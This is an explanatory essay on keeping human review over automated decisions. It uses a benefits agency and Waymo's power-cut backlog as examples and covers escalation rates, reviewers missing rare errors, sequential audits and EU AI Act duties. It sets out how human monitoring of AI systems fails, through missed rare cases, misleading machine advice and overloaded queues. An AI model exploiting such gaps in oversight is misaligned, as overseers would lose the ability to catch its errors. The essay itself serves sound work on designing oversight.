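For example, suppose a formula for yes-or-no predictions is right in 90% of ordinary cases, and one case in 1,000 contains a broken leg. A person spots the broken leg but also mistakes ten of the other 999 cases for exceptions. The formula was right in about nine of those ten, so overruling it in all eleven cases corrects about two predictions, including the broken leg, and spoils about nine.

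Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the Dane County judge demanded unnecessary bail less often than someone following the score would have.

The most famous person to overrule a machine is probably Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer. In 1983 a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged a real attack unlikely, partly because five was so few. This reasoning was a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, because it came from outside the system's data. He was right, as the system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the story but warns against concluding much from one case, since nobody counts the times such systems worked well.

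### How many failures remain

Suppose the machine passes some cases to people instead of deciding them alone, which is called escalation. A person can prevent a failure only if the case reaches them and they then correct it. Write *s* for the chance that a failing case reaches a person, and *h* for the chance that the person corrects it. People then prevent a share *sh* of the failures, and the remaining failure rate is

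*p*(1 − *sh*)

If *s* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.7, people prevent 56% of failures and 44% remain. A machine that would cause five grave failures a year on its own would still cause 2.2.

| Share of failures that remain | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.7 | *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| *s* = 0.8 | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| *s* = 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Good reviewers can't make up for poor escalation. If only half of the failing cases reach them, at least half of the failures remain. Overlap between human and machine mistakes often limits *h*. If caseworkers would themselves make half of the system's grave mistakes, *h* is unlikely to be much above 0.5.

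Reliable review could also shorten the parallel test. If *s* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.7, the machine alone could cause 2.3 grave failures in 100,000 decisions, and the whole process would still meet the agency's limit of one. Ruling out the higher rate takes about 132,000 decisions without a grave failure, or a little over three months instead of 7.2. But the agency would need to know *s* and *h*, and both are hard to measure.

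The formula also leaves out the failures that reviewers cause. Suppose the machine escalates 2% of applications, or 10,000 a year, and these include four of the five grave failures. With *h* at 0.7, reviewers prevent 2.8 a year. If they also change a correct award to a wrong refusal in one of every 5,000 escalated files, leaving a household with nothing each time, they add two grave failures a year, and the total is 4.2 instead of 2.2. If that error rate exceeded about one in 3,600, review would cause more grave failures than it prevented. The objection of Dawes, Faust and Meehl applies here. Because reviewers see thousands of correct decisions for every grave failure, even a slight tendency to overrule correct ones can cancel the benefit.

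### Testing whether the right cases reach people

To show that *s* is at least 0.9, the agency must observe failures and check whether the machine escalated them. If *s* were exactly 0.9, the chance that *n* failures all reached a person would be 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29. At five grave failures a year, collecting 29 takes nearly six years.

| Lowest *s* to show with 95% confidence | Failures needed, all escalated | Time at five failures a year |
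|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 year |
| 80% | 14 | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 29 | 5.8 years |
| 95% | 59 | 12 years |
| 99% | 299 | 60 years |

If the planned six-month trial contained three grave failures and the machine escalated them all, the agency could conclude only that *s* is at least 37%. A good escalation rule may also fail the longer test. If the true *s* is 95%, the chance that all 29 failures will reach a person is only 23%. Allowing one miss raises the number of failures needed to 46, which would take about nine years to collect.

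This test takes longer when the machine is safer. If the machine caused one grave failure every two years, collecting 29 would take 58 years. So an agency can't easily use escalation to make up for a parallel test that was too short, because it would learn about both the machine and the escalation from the same few failures.

It is better to measure *s* during the parallel test than after the handover. During the test, the machine can record which cases it would have escalated, and reviewers can compare that record with the failures they find among the disagreements. After the handover, nobody reads the cases that the machine decides alone, so failures among them are discovered only if the applicant complains. The known failures will therefore mostly be escalated ones, and *s* will look higher than it is.

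A fixed rule for referring cases to a person avoids much of the problem. If the agency defines grave failures by recorded income and sends every refusal of a household with no recorded income to a person, *s* is close to 1, provided that the income records are right and the software applies the rule. Engineers can check in an afternoon whether the software applies it. A rule that refers cases only when the system reports low confidence is less reliable, because a corrupted wage file may not lower the system's confidence.

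Measuring *h* from real failures is no quicker. To estimate an *h* of about 0.7 to within ten percentage points, the agency would need to watch reviewers handle about 80 failing cases. If reviewers receive four such cases a year, this would take 20 years. Most evidence on *h* therefore comes from experiments in which researchers supply the failures.

### People overlook what they rarely see

People can catch machine errors when the errors are common, though they can still miss many. In Michigan, reviewers later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that an investigator had taken up. If the two groups of cases were alike at the start and investigators dropped no true findings, then investigators removed about 73 of every 85 false findings, or 86%. This figure is rough because the computer may have passed its stronger cases to investigators.

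The agency's reviewers would have a much harder task, because only four of their 10,000 files a year, or one in 2,500, would contain a grave failure. Psychologists call this share the prevalence and have found that people miss more targets as it falls.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. They also decided faster that nothing was there when tools were rare.

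Researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, luggage scans and medical images, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One objection is that people get used to pressing "absent" and sometimes press it by accident, so Kunar and colleagues let participants correct their previous answer. Such slips are a less likely explanation in a clinic, where doctors write a report on each patient.

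The best clinical evidence comes from *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, for which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read only those 100 cases in a laboratory, so that prevalence was 50%, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists and each of the other eight by at least one.

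The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it can't easily explain why they found more cancers. The 30% is also uncertain because it is based on only 50 cancers, and its 95% range is about 18% to 45%. Still, the cancers were clearly visible to the same group of experts in another setting.

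Even a 1% prevalence is high compared with the agency's. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

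The agency's grave failures would be even rarer among the escalated files. If *h* were 0.27 and *s* were 0.8, 78% of the failures would remain, or 3.9 a year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers have more at stake than players and can take longer over each file. Reading a file is also different from searching a picture. But the experiments are a good reason for the agency not to assume an *h* of 0.7 merely because its reviewers are experts.

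Researchers disagree about why the misses happen. One common account is that people stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to report a find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest instead that people stop paying attention. Their 60 participants each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers couldn't assign people to daydream at random, so this isn't firm proof of the cause. If they are right, giving reviewers more varied work may help more than telling them to look harder.

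### When the machine's answer misleads the reviewer

A reviewer who checks a machine's decision usually sees that decision first. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, of how this affected nurses. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting important vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

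The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Doing 100% worse would mean that they could not tell emergencies from other cases at all, and doing worse than that would mean that they rated other cases as more urgent than emergencies. Adding the notes made no significant difference.

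The nurses easily handled some cases on which the algorithm did badly, but when they saw its wrong prediction, they got those cases wrong too. A parallel test can therefore overstate *h*, because caseworkers in the test decide without seeing the machine's answer. They may correctly decide 70% of the applications on which it fails. After the handover they see its answer first, and may correctly decide far fewer.

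This may not show up in an average. If the AI were always either very accurate or very misleading, and the gains and losses were in the middle of the ranges above, the nurses would do better on average as long as it was accurate about two times in three. A benefits machine that failed gravely in one case in 100,000 would greatly improve average performance while leaving people least able to help in the cases that matter most. The experiment doesn't show how low *h* would be in practice, because the researchers chose cases to include bad predictions and nearly all the participants were students. However, they report that experience doesn't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistake.

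People may also get worse at the work when a machine does part of it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop is about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

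This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have growths. But if the drop does reflect a loss of skill, it took only a few months, even though these doctors were still doing colonoscopies every week. A caseworker who has stopped deciding ordinary applications could lose more skill.

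### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker sends back advice but doesn't take over the driving.

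Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to get them off the road. Tow truck operators told reporters they had been removing the cars for hours.

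Before Waymo published its account, several experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Smith considered the same explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, as well as the possibility that the cars rejected the advice they received. He also suggested that the company might sort and assign requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Some stopped cars were blocking other Waymos, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo's account supports the idea of a backlog but doesn't give the number of requests or staff, so outsiders can't work out how large the shortage was.

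In terms of the formula, the cars did escalate, but a correction doesn't help if it arrives too late, so *h* falls when people can't keep up with the requests. Requests for help are also most likely to arrive together in unusual situations, because every car meets the same dark signals on the same evening. A prompt answer can also be wrong, as when the remote worker in Michigan told a car in Austin that it could pass a stopped school bus.

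Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the federal road safety agency, told Axios that people could have expected this because California loses power all the time.

### Why average workload is the wrong basis for staffing

Suppose each of the agency's reviewers can handle ten escalated files a day. At 40 files a day, four reviewers could do the work on average, but they would have no spare time to recover from a busy day. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and handling times, the average wait is

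*u*/(1 − *u*) × the average time per case

where *u* is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. At 80%, an applicant waits for about four cases' worth of work. At 95%, the figure is 19, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

The agency might therefore employ five reviewers, who together can handle 50 files a day. Suppose a ten-year flood then leads 5,000 households to apply without proof of address over ten working days, and the escalation rule correctly sends all 5,000 applications to a person. Spread over ten years, they raise the average only from 40 files a day to 42, so five reviewers still appear to be more than enough.

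During the flood, 540 files arrive each day, and after ten days 4,900 are waiting. Once the rush is over, the reviewers have time for only ten extra files a day, so clearing the backlog would take 490 working days, or nearly two years. To finish everything within four weeks of the start of the flood, the agency would need 29 reviewers.

A parallel test wouldn't reveal this shortage of people even if the flood came during the test. People are still deciding every application then, so escalated files don't wait in a separate queue. The shortage appears only after the handover, when most of those people have moved to other work.

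The harm from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. Smith argues that a car which simply stops in a traffic lane while waiting for help is not in a safe state. A benefits agency can choose a safer default. It could pay households with no recorded income a provisional amount until someone has read their file. It could also review those households' files first instead of in order of arrival, which with 29 reviewers might get them an answer in days rather than weeks.

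### What helps reviewers

Telling people to be more careful has often failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of rarity persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, filmed, or shown which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. Signing a pledge to do their best didn't help, but stressing the medical importance of the task did. Falsely telling participants that they were missing 40% of cancers when most people missed 20% led them to miss fewer, but also to report more cancers that weren't there. Professional reviewers already know that their work matters, so these results may not apply to them.

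**Inserted test cases** have better evidence behind them. Airports in many countries project pictures of weapons onto scans of real luggage and tell screeners that a weapon was artificial as soon as they detect it. Becker and colleagues tested this principle with 102 students who searched for a letter in 250 displays, one in ten of which contained it. In some blocks, they added 50 more displays followed by feedback. The students then found more of the real targets, without more false alarms. But the evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts at a remedy. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these increased false alarms.

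The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. In a second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every inserted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. When a fifth of the inserted targets were Os, detection of Os improved a little. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, inserted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%. People looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often, but they didn't look at more items.

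So planting files with missing wage records would probably help the agency's reviewers catch missing wage records, but it might not help them catch the shared shelter address. Planted files are more useful for measuring *h*, though they have the same limits as in a parallel test. Measuring *h* would take 80 planted files, or two weeks at eight a day, while preventing misses may take a steady supply. Becker and colleagues' students saw one inserted display for every five real ones. At that rate, the agency would have to plant eight files a day for as long as it wanted the benefit. The Boston radiologists still missed 30% of the inserted cancers when the inserted cases raised prevalence only to 1%.

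**Drills** test what happens when many cases arrive at once. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. The agency could send 500 edited files a day through its escalation queue for two days to learn whether the software sorts them properly and how quickly extra staff can start. It would learn little about *h*, since staff would soon realise that every odd file belonged to the drill. Smith advises more broadly that companies plan with local officials for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff, because a drill that assumes working telephones could miss the main problem.

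In a **blind second decision**, the reviewer decides the case before seeing the machine's answer, so misleading advice can't influence that decision. A third person settles any disagreement. This should preserve the judgement that nurses showed when they worked without AI, and it keeps reviewers in practice. It doesn't catch errors that people and machines share, and the third person can still overrule a correct answer, as arbitrators did with 93 cancers that Google's system had flagged.

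It is also unclear how much a second person helps with rare targets. Kunar and colleagues cite two studies in which having two people search reduced the effect of rarity, but Becker and colleagues cite one of them, by Wolfe's group, as finding no reduction. A reviewer who decides blind at least has to reach an answer, whereas one who checks a finished decision can approve it without really reading the file.

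**Reserve staff** are the only remedy of these that adds capacity. In the flood example, the agency would need 24 people beyond its usual five reviewers. Former caseworkers are the obvious candidates, but they would need regular practice. If each decided ten ordinary applications one day a month, without seeing the machine's answers, the group would decide about 2,900 a year. These decisions would also give the agency a small parallel test that continued after the handover. The agency would have to pay for these days even in the nine years out of ten without a flood.

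Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check when signals are dark. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often the remote workers had corrected the cars' mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

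## Deciding how long to keep human review

After its trial, the benefits agency has to decide, as Waymo did, how many human checks to keep. A person could check every automated decision before it takes effect, only some, or none.

### What one review is worth

If *L* is the loss from one failure, and *p* and *h* are again the failure rate and the chance that a reviewer corrects a failure, reviewing a case is worth on average

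*p* × *h* × *L*

Suppose the agency values the harm of one grave failure at $1 million, which includes the lost benefit and any eviction or illness that follows. Suppose also that reviewers correct 70% of grave failures, which may be optimistic for failures this rare. The table shows what a review is worth after a six-month trial with no grave failures.

| Failure rate used | Grave failures a year | Value of one review | Value of reviewing all 500,000 cases |
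|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 6 | $8.40 | $4.2 million |
| Mean, uniform prior | 2 | $2.80 | $1.4 million |
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 1 | $1.40 | $0.7 million |

If a review takes six minutes and costs $5, checking every application costs $2.5 million a year. That is worth paying at the upper bound but not at either mean.

The agency can avoid much of this disagreement by reviewing only some cases. Suppose the machine escalates 2% of applications, and these include 80% of the grave failures. Using the uniform prior's mean, reviewing an escalated file is worth $112, while reviewing any other file is worth $0.57, and only $1.71 even at the upper bound. So the agency should review the escalated files and leave the rest, whichever rate it uses. But this conclusion depends on the 80% figure, which a six-month trial can't measure well.

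As with escalated files, reviewers' own mistakes could cancel the benefit. If reviewers checked every application, they would cancel it by causing one new grave failure in every 357,000 files, at the uniform prior's mean.

### The mean or the upper bound

As in the choice between caseworkers and the machine, the mean is a better guide than the upper bound to preventing the most harm. Checking everything costs $2.5 million a year and, at the uniform prior's mean, prevents harm worth $1.4 million. An agency that used the upper bound would pay the extra $1.1 million because of a failure rate that the machine probably doesn't have, when it could spend that money on reserve staff for a flood.

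However, the mean depends on the choice of prior and on the assumption that failures are independent. It halves if the agency chooses the Jeffreys prior. If failures came in bursts of 40, as with the corrupted wage file, the mean would be 80 grave failures a year, and reviewing a case would be worth $112. The assumption about bursts changes the value of a review fortyfold, compared with threefold for the choice between the mean and the upper bound, so the agency should probably spend more of its time on the assumption about bursts.

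The agency can use the upper bound both to promise a limit on failures and to check whether it could tolerate the consequences of being wrong. Leaving six households a year without an income might be tolerable for a few months if the agency finds them quickly and pays them back, but the same failure rate might not be tolerable if each failure could kill someone.

### The cost of waiting

The agency could also extend the parallel test, but caseworkers' mistakes would keep taking effect during that time. Suppose caseworkers cause five grave failures a year and the machine would cause two, the mean of the uniform prior. Each extra month of testing would then cause an average of 0.25 more grave failures than using the machine, or $250,000 of additional harm.

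With a uniform prior, there is an 8% chance after the clean six-month trial that the machine is worse than the caseworkers. If it is worse, it causes about two more grave failures a year than they do, on average. An early handover is therefore expected to cause 0.16 grave failures a year (8% of two) and prevent about 3.2. Waiting another six months would avoid at most 0.08 grave failures, but would allow about 1.6 that the machine would have prevented.

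This is a strong argument against long tests only when failures are scattered through ordinary cases. The ten-year flood alone would add an average of 100 grave failures a year, far more than the three a year the machine is expected to prevent, and the trial probably didn't include such a flood. The caseworkers' rate of five a year is also a fairly rough estimate.

The agency can let the machine make decisions and have people review them, rather than run another six months of testing or drop all checks. If reviewers correct 70% of the machine's two grave failures a year, 0.6 a year remain, which is fewer than either the caseworkers or the machine would produce alone. The agency then has to decide how quickly to reduce the review.

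### Releasing decisions in stages

Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* decisions will contain no grave failures after *n* decisions without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The agency can set the size of each stage by choosing how high this chance must be and solving for *m*. For a 95% chance, *m* is about *n*/19, and for a 90% chance, it is about *n*/9.

After the six-month trial, *n* is 250,000, so the agency could leave about 13,200 decisions unreviewed in the first month and accept a 5% risk of a grave failure among them. People would still review the other 68% of that month's decisions. The table applies only if no grave failures occur and the agency would have noticed any that did.

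| Months after the trial | Clean decisions so far | Share of the month's cases left unreviewed, 95% target | Same, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 32% | 67% |
| 3 | 375,000 | 47% | 100% |
| 6 | 500,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 13 | 792,000 | 100% | 100% |

The agency has a 32% chance of getting through the 13 months of the 95% schedule without a grave failure under the uniform prior, and a 56% chance under the Jeffreys prior. After one grave failure, it should roughly halve the number of decisions it leaves unreviewed, and after two it should cut them to a third of the original number. It should also find out what went wrong, since even one failure could justify stopping altogether if its cause obviously affects other decisions.

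The unreviewed decisions are a problem for this schedule, because the agency may never hear about failures among them. If it counted only the reviewed cases as evidence, it could leave 66% of cases unreviewed after 13 months instead of all of them. That share would approach 100% but never reach it, because the agency gathers less evidence as it reviews fewer cases. To finish the schedule, it needs another way to notice wrong refusals, such as a phone call to every refused household with no recorded income.

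Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a more formal version of this idea for driverless cars, which Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". An operator starts with little exposure, which limits the harm if the car is worse than expected. The operator then calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of no failures over a fixed future period, and extends the service as safe driving raises that limit.

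A simple calculation shows how much initial confidence matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the machine has no fault that could cause a grave failure, and assumes nothing about how serious a fault would be if there were one. The worst case is a fault with about an even chance of staying hidden through the six-month trial. A more serious fault would probably have shown up during the trial, and a milder one would probably stay hidden for longer.

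| Confidence before the trial that the machine has no such fault | Lowest chance that the next six months are clean |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |

For comparison, the uniform prior gives 50%. The gap grows over longer periods. With 90% initial confidence, the chance of five more clean years is at least 93%, compared with 9% under the uniform prior. The uniform prior assigns zero probability to the machine never failing, so the chance of a clean record falls toward zero as the period lengthens.

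As with other strong priors, the 90% is easier to defend for a short fixed rule than for a learned program.

Doubts about independence also limit how much confidence clean running can give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that if a system may be free of faults, clean tests can't reduce confidence in it but may stop increasing it. For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that there are no faults and thinks there is a 5% chance that one success makes the next more likely. On the least favourable assumptions, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is within the limit can never exceed 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%, so no number of clean decisions would raise it to 95%.

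### Watching the results every day

During a staged release, the agency will want to look at the results constantly. But ordinary statistical tests allow only one look, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose the machine's failure rate is exactly at the limit of one in 100,000. If the agency runs a new test every month on all the results so far, each with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, its chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about 10%. If it keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm becomes certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

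The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945. His sequential test compares two possible failure rates after every case and stops as soon as the evidence for one is strong enough. The agency might compare its limit of one in 100,000 with a rate of three in 100,000. After *n* decisions and *k* failures, the results are more probable at the higher rate by a factor of about

3<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−0.00002*n*</sup>

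Each failure triples the likelihood ratio, and about 55,000 decisions without a failure bring it back down to where it was. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the higher failure rate, Wald's rule raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16. It gives the all-clear when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

Three grave failures in the first 25,000 decisions give a ratio of 27 × 0.61, or 16.4, so they raise an alarm after less than three weeks. A machine exactly at the limit would have three or more grave failures that early in only about one in 460 trials.

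| Grave failures so far | Wald's alarm, if they occur within | Wald's all-clear, after | Anytime-valid alarm, if they occur within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 78,000 decisions | – |
| 1 | – | 133,000 | – |
| 2 | – | 188,000 | – |
| 3 | 26,000 decisions | 243,000 | 15,000 decisions |
| 4 | 81,000 | 298,000 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 136,000 | 353,000 | 125,000 |

On average, Wald's test takes about 160,000 decisions to reach a result, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 300,000. But when Wald's test gives the all-clear after 78,000 decisions without a failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate as high as 3.8 in 100,000, which is above the higher of the two rates the agency compared.

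Wald's test also stops once it gives the all-clear, but the agency wants to keep watching for as long as the machine is in use. Anytime-valid tests allow this, using the same kind of betting as Li and colleagues' method for new kinds of failure. Here the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is above the limit. If it isn't, the chance of *ever* turning that $1 into $20 is at most 5%. The agency can therefore check the gambler's total after every decision and raise an alarm only when it reaches $20. The simplest bet uses the same ratio as Wald's test, but with a threshold of 20 instead of 16 to allow unlimited checks. The last column of the table shows the effect.

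The same method can show that the machine is safe enough if the gambler bets that the failure rate is below the limit. A gambler who bets that the machine never fails reaches $20 after 300,000 clean decisions, the same number the rule of three gives, but loses everything if the machine fails once. A gambler who bets on a failure rate of one in a million needs 333,000 clean decisions, or eight months, to reach $20. If one failure occurs, this gambler loses 90% of the money and needs 589,000 decisions in total.

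A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs only 474,000. The advantage of the bet is that the agency doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. It can continue after a failure, which would raise the error rate of an ordinary test.

Anytime-valid tests can still be slow to raise an alarm. If the machine's rate of grave failures is three in 100,000 from the start, the test takes about 260,000 decisions on average to raise one, and the machine causes about eight grave failures in that time. The alarm takes longer if the machine runs at the limit for two years before a software update makes it worse. By the time of the update, the gambler has lost nearly everything, and winning it back takes about 23 months.

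The gambler can hold some money back for bets that start later. If the gambler divides the dollar equally among 36 monthly starting dates, the alarm comes after about 13 months, but about 16 grave failures will have happened by then. With failures this rare, the agency should investigate each one as it happens and use the statistical alarm mainly to settle arguments about whether a run of failures was bad luck.

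### Searching for weak groups

Anytime-valid tests are much faster when failures are common in some group of cases. Zhou and colleagues studied auditors who choose each case based on earlier results. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because cases chosen to find failures don't represent all cases. Their method tests only whether the system performs below a set standard on any group that makes up at least 5% of all cases.

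In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from doctors' notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The researchers set the standard for accuracy at 83%. Their automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones where the model did badly.

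An auditor who started in a category with 58% accuracy could gather strong evidence quickly. Each error would multiply the stake by about 2.5 and each correct answer by 0.7, so the stake would typically reach $20 after about 20 cases. Similarly, in another of their experiments, on science questions, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence about a system than failing it. Zhou and colleagues found that audits with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak group, because the auditor never concentrated on that group. They prove that a pass shows the system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists. They also prove that an auditor can't usefully declare a pass before completing all the cases set aside for the search.

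The benefits agency could use this method to look for a large group, such as self-employed applicants, for whom the machine makes many ordinary mistakes. Reviewing a few dozen well-chosen files a month might be enough. The method won't find 200 households at one shelter, because they make up far less than 5% of applications.

### How drug regulators handle rare harms

Drug regulators have accepted for decades that trials miss rare harms. Their international guideline, ICH E1, covers medicines that people take for more than six months to treat non-life-threatening conditions. The US FDA adopted it as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995).

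According to the text published by the European regulator, EMA, 300 to 600 patients should usually be enough to observe delayed side effects that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. This is close to the rule of three, under which 600 patients give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 0.5% of patients.

Some side effects appear only after more than six months, so some patients must take the drug for a year. In the Japanese regulator PMDA's version of the guideline, 100 such patients are acceptable. If none of the 100 has a particular reaction, the upper bound on its yearly risk is still 3%. According to the guideline, the number of patients to follow for a year is largely a matter of judgement and practicality.

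A drug side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 has a 6% chance of appearing in a trial of 600 patients. If a million people later take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them. Regulators approve the drug anyway, because requiring trials with tens of thousands of patients would delay treatment for everyone else. They rely on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harm after approval, and they can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

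The benefits agency can copy this approach, and in some ways it is better placed, because a wrongly refused payment can be made later, whereas nobody can undo a year of taking a harmful drug. The agency has a record of every decision, so if it discovers in March that the machine mishandles fostering allowances, it can find all the foster carers refused since January and pay them.

But surveillance works only if somebody suspects a problem. A patient with an unusual rash may well blame a new pill, but a family that receives a refusal letter may just believe it. The pill also stays the same after approval, while the supplier of a decision system may replace its model every few months. An agency that relies on surveillance should therefore look for failures itself rather than wait for complaints, which came late in Michigan.

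### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Two of the Act's articles bear directly on how long to keep human review.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system's output and stop it safely. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

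The article doesn't require a person to check every decision. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from their bodies or faces, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The agency could probably comply by having staff review escalated cases and monitor the rest, if they had the time and authority to intervene.

The second, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, makes suppliers follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for this plan by 2 September 2027. The EU originally intended the template to be binding, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, made it voluntary so that suppliers would have more flexibility.

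The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement doesn't formally cover Article 72. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the later dates are for the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. This probably makes little practical difference, since Article 72 makes suppliers monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply until the later dates.

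Public authorities and their suppliers have longer to bring a system into compliance if it is already in use before December 2027. Their deadline is 2 August 2030, unless they significantly change the system's design first.

Neither article sets a minimum test length, a number of cases or a maximum failure rate. Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows suppliers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release for up to six months, with a possible extension of six more. If this limit covers a parallel test, the agency would need the extension to collect its 300,000 clean decisions.
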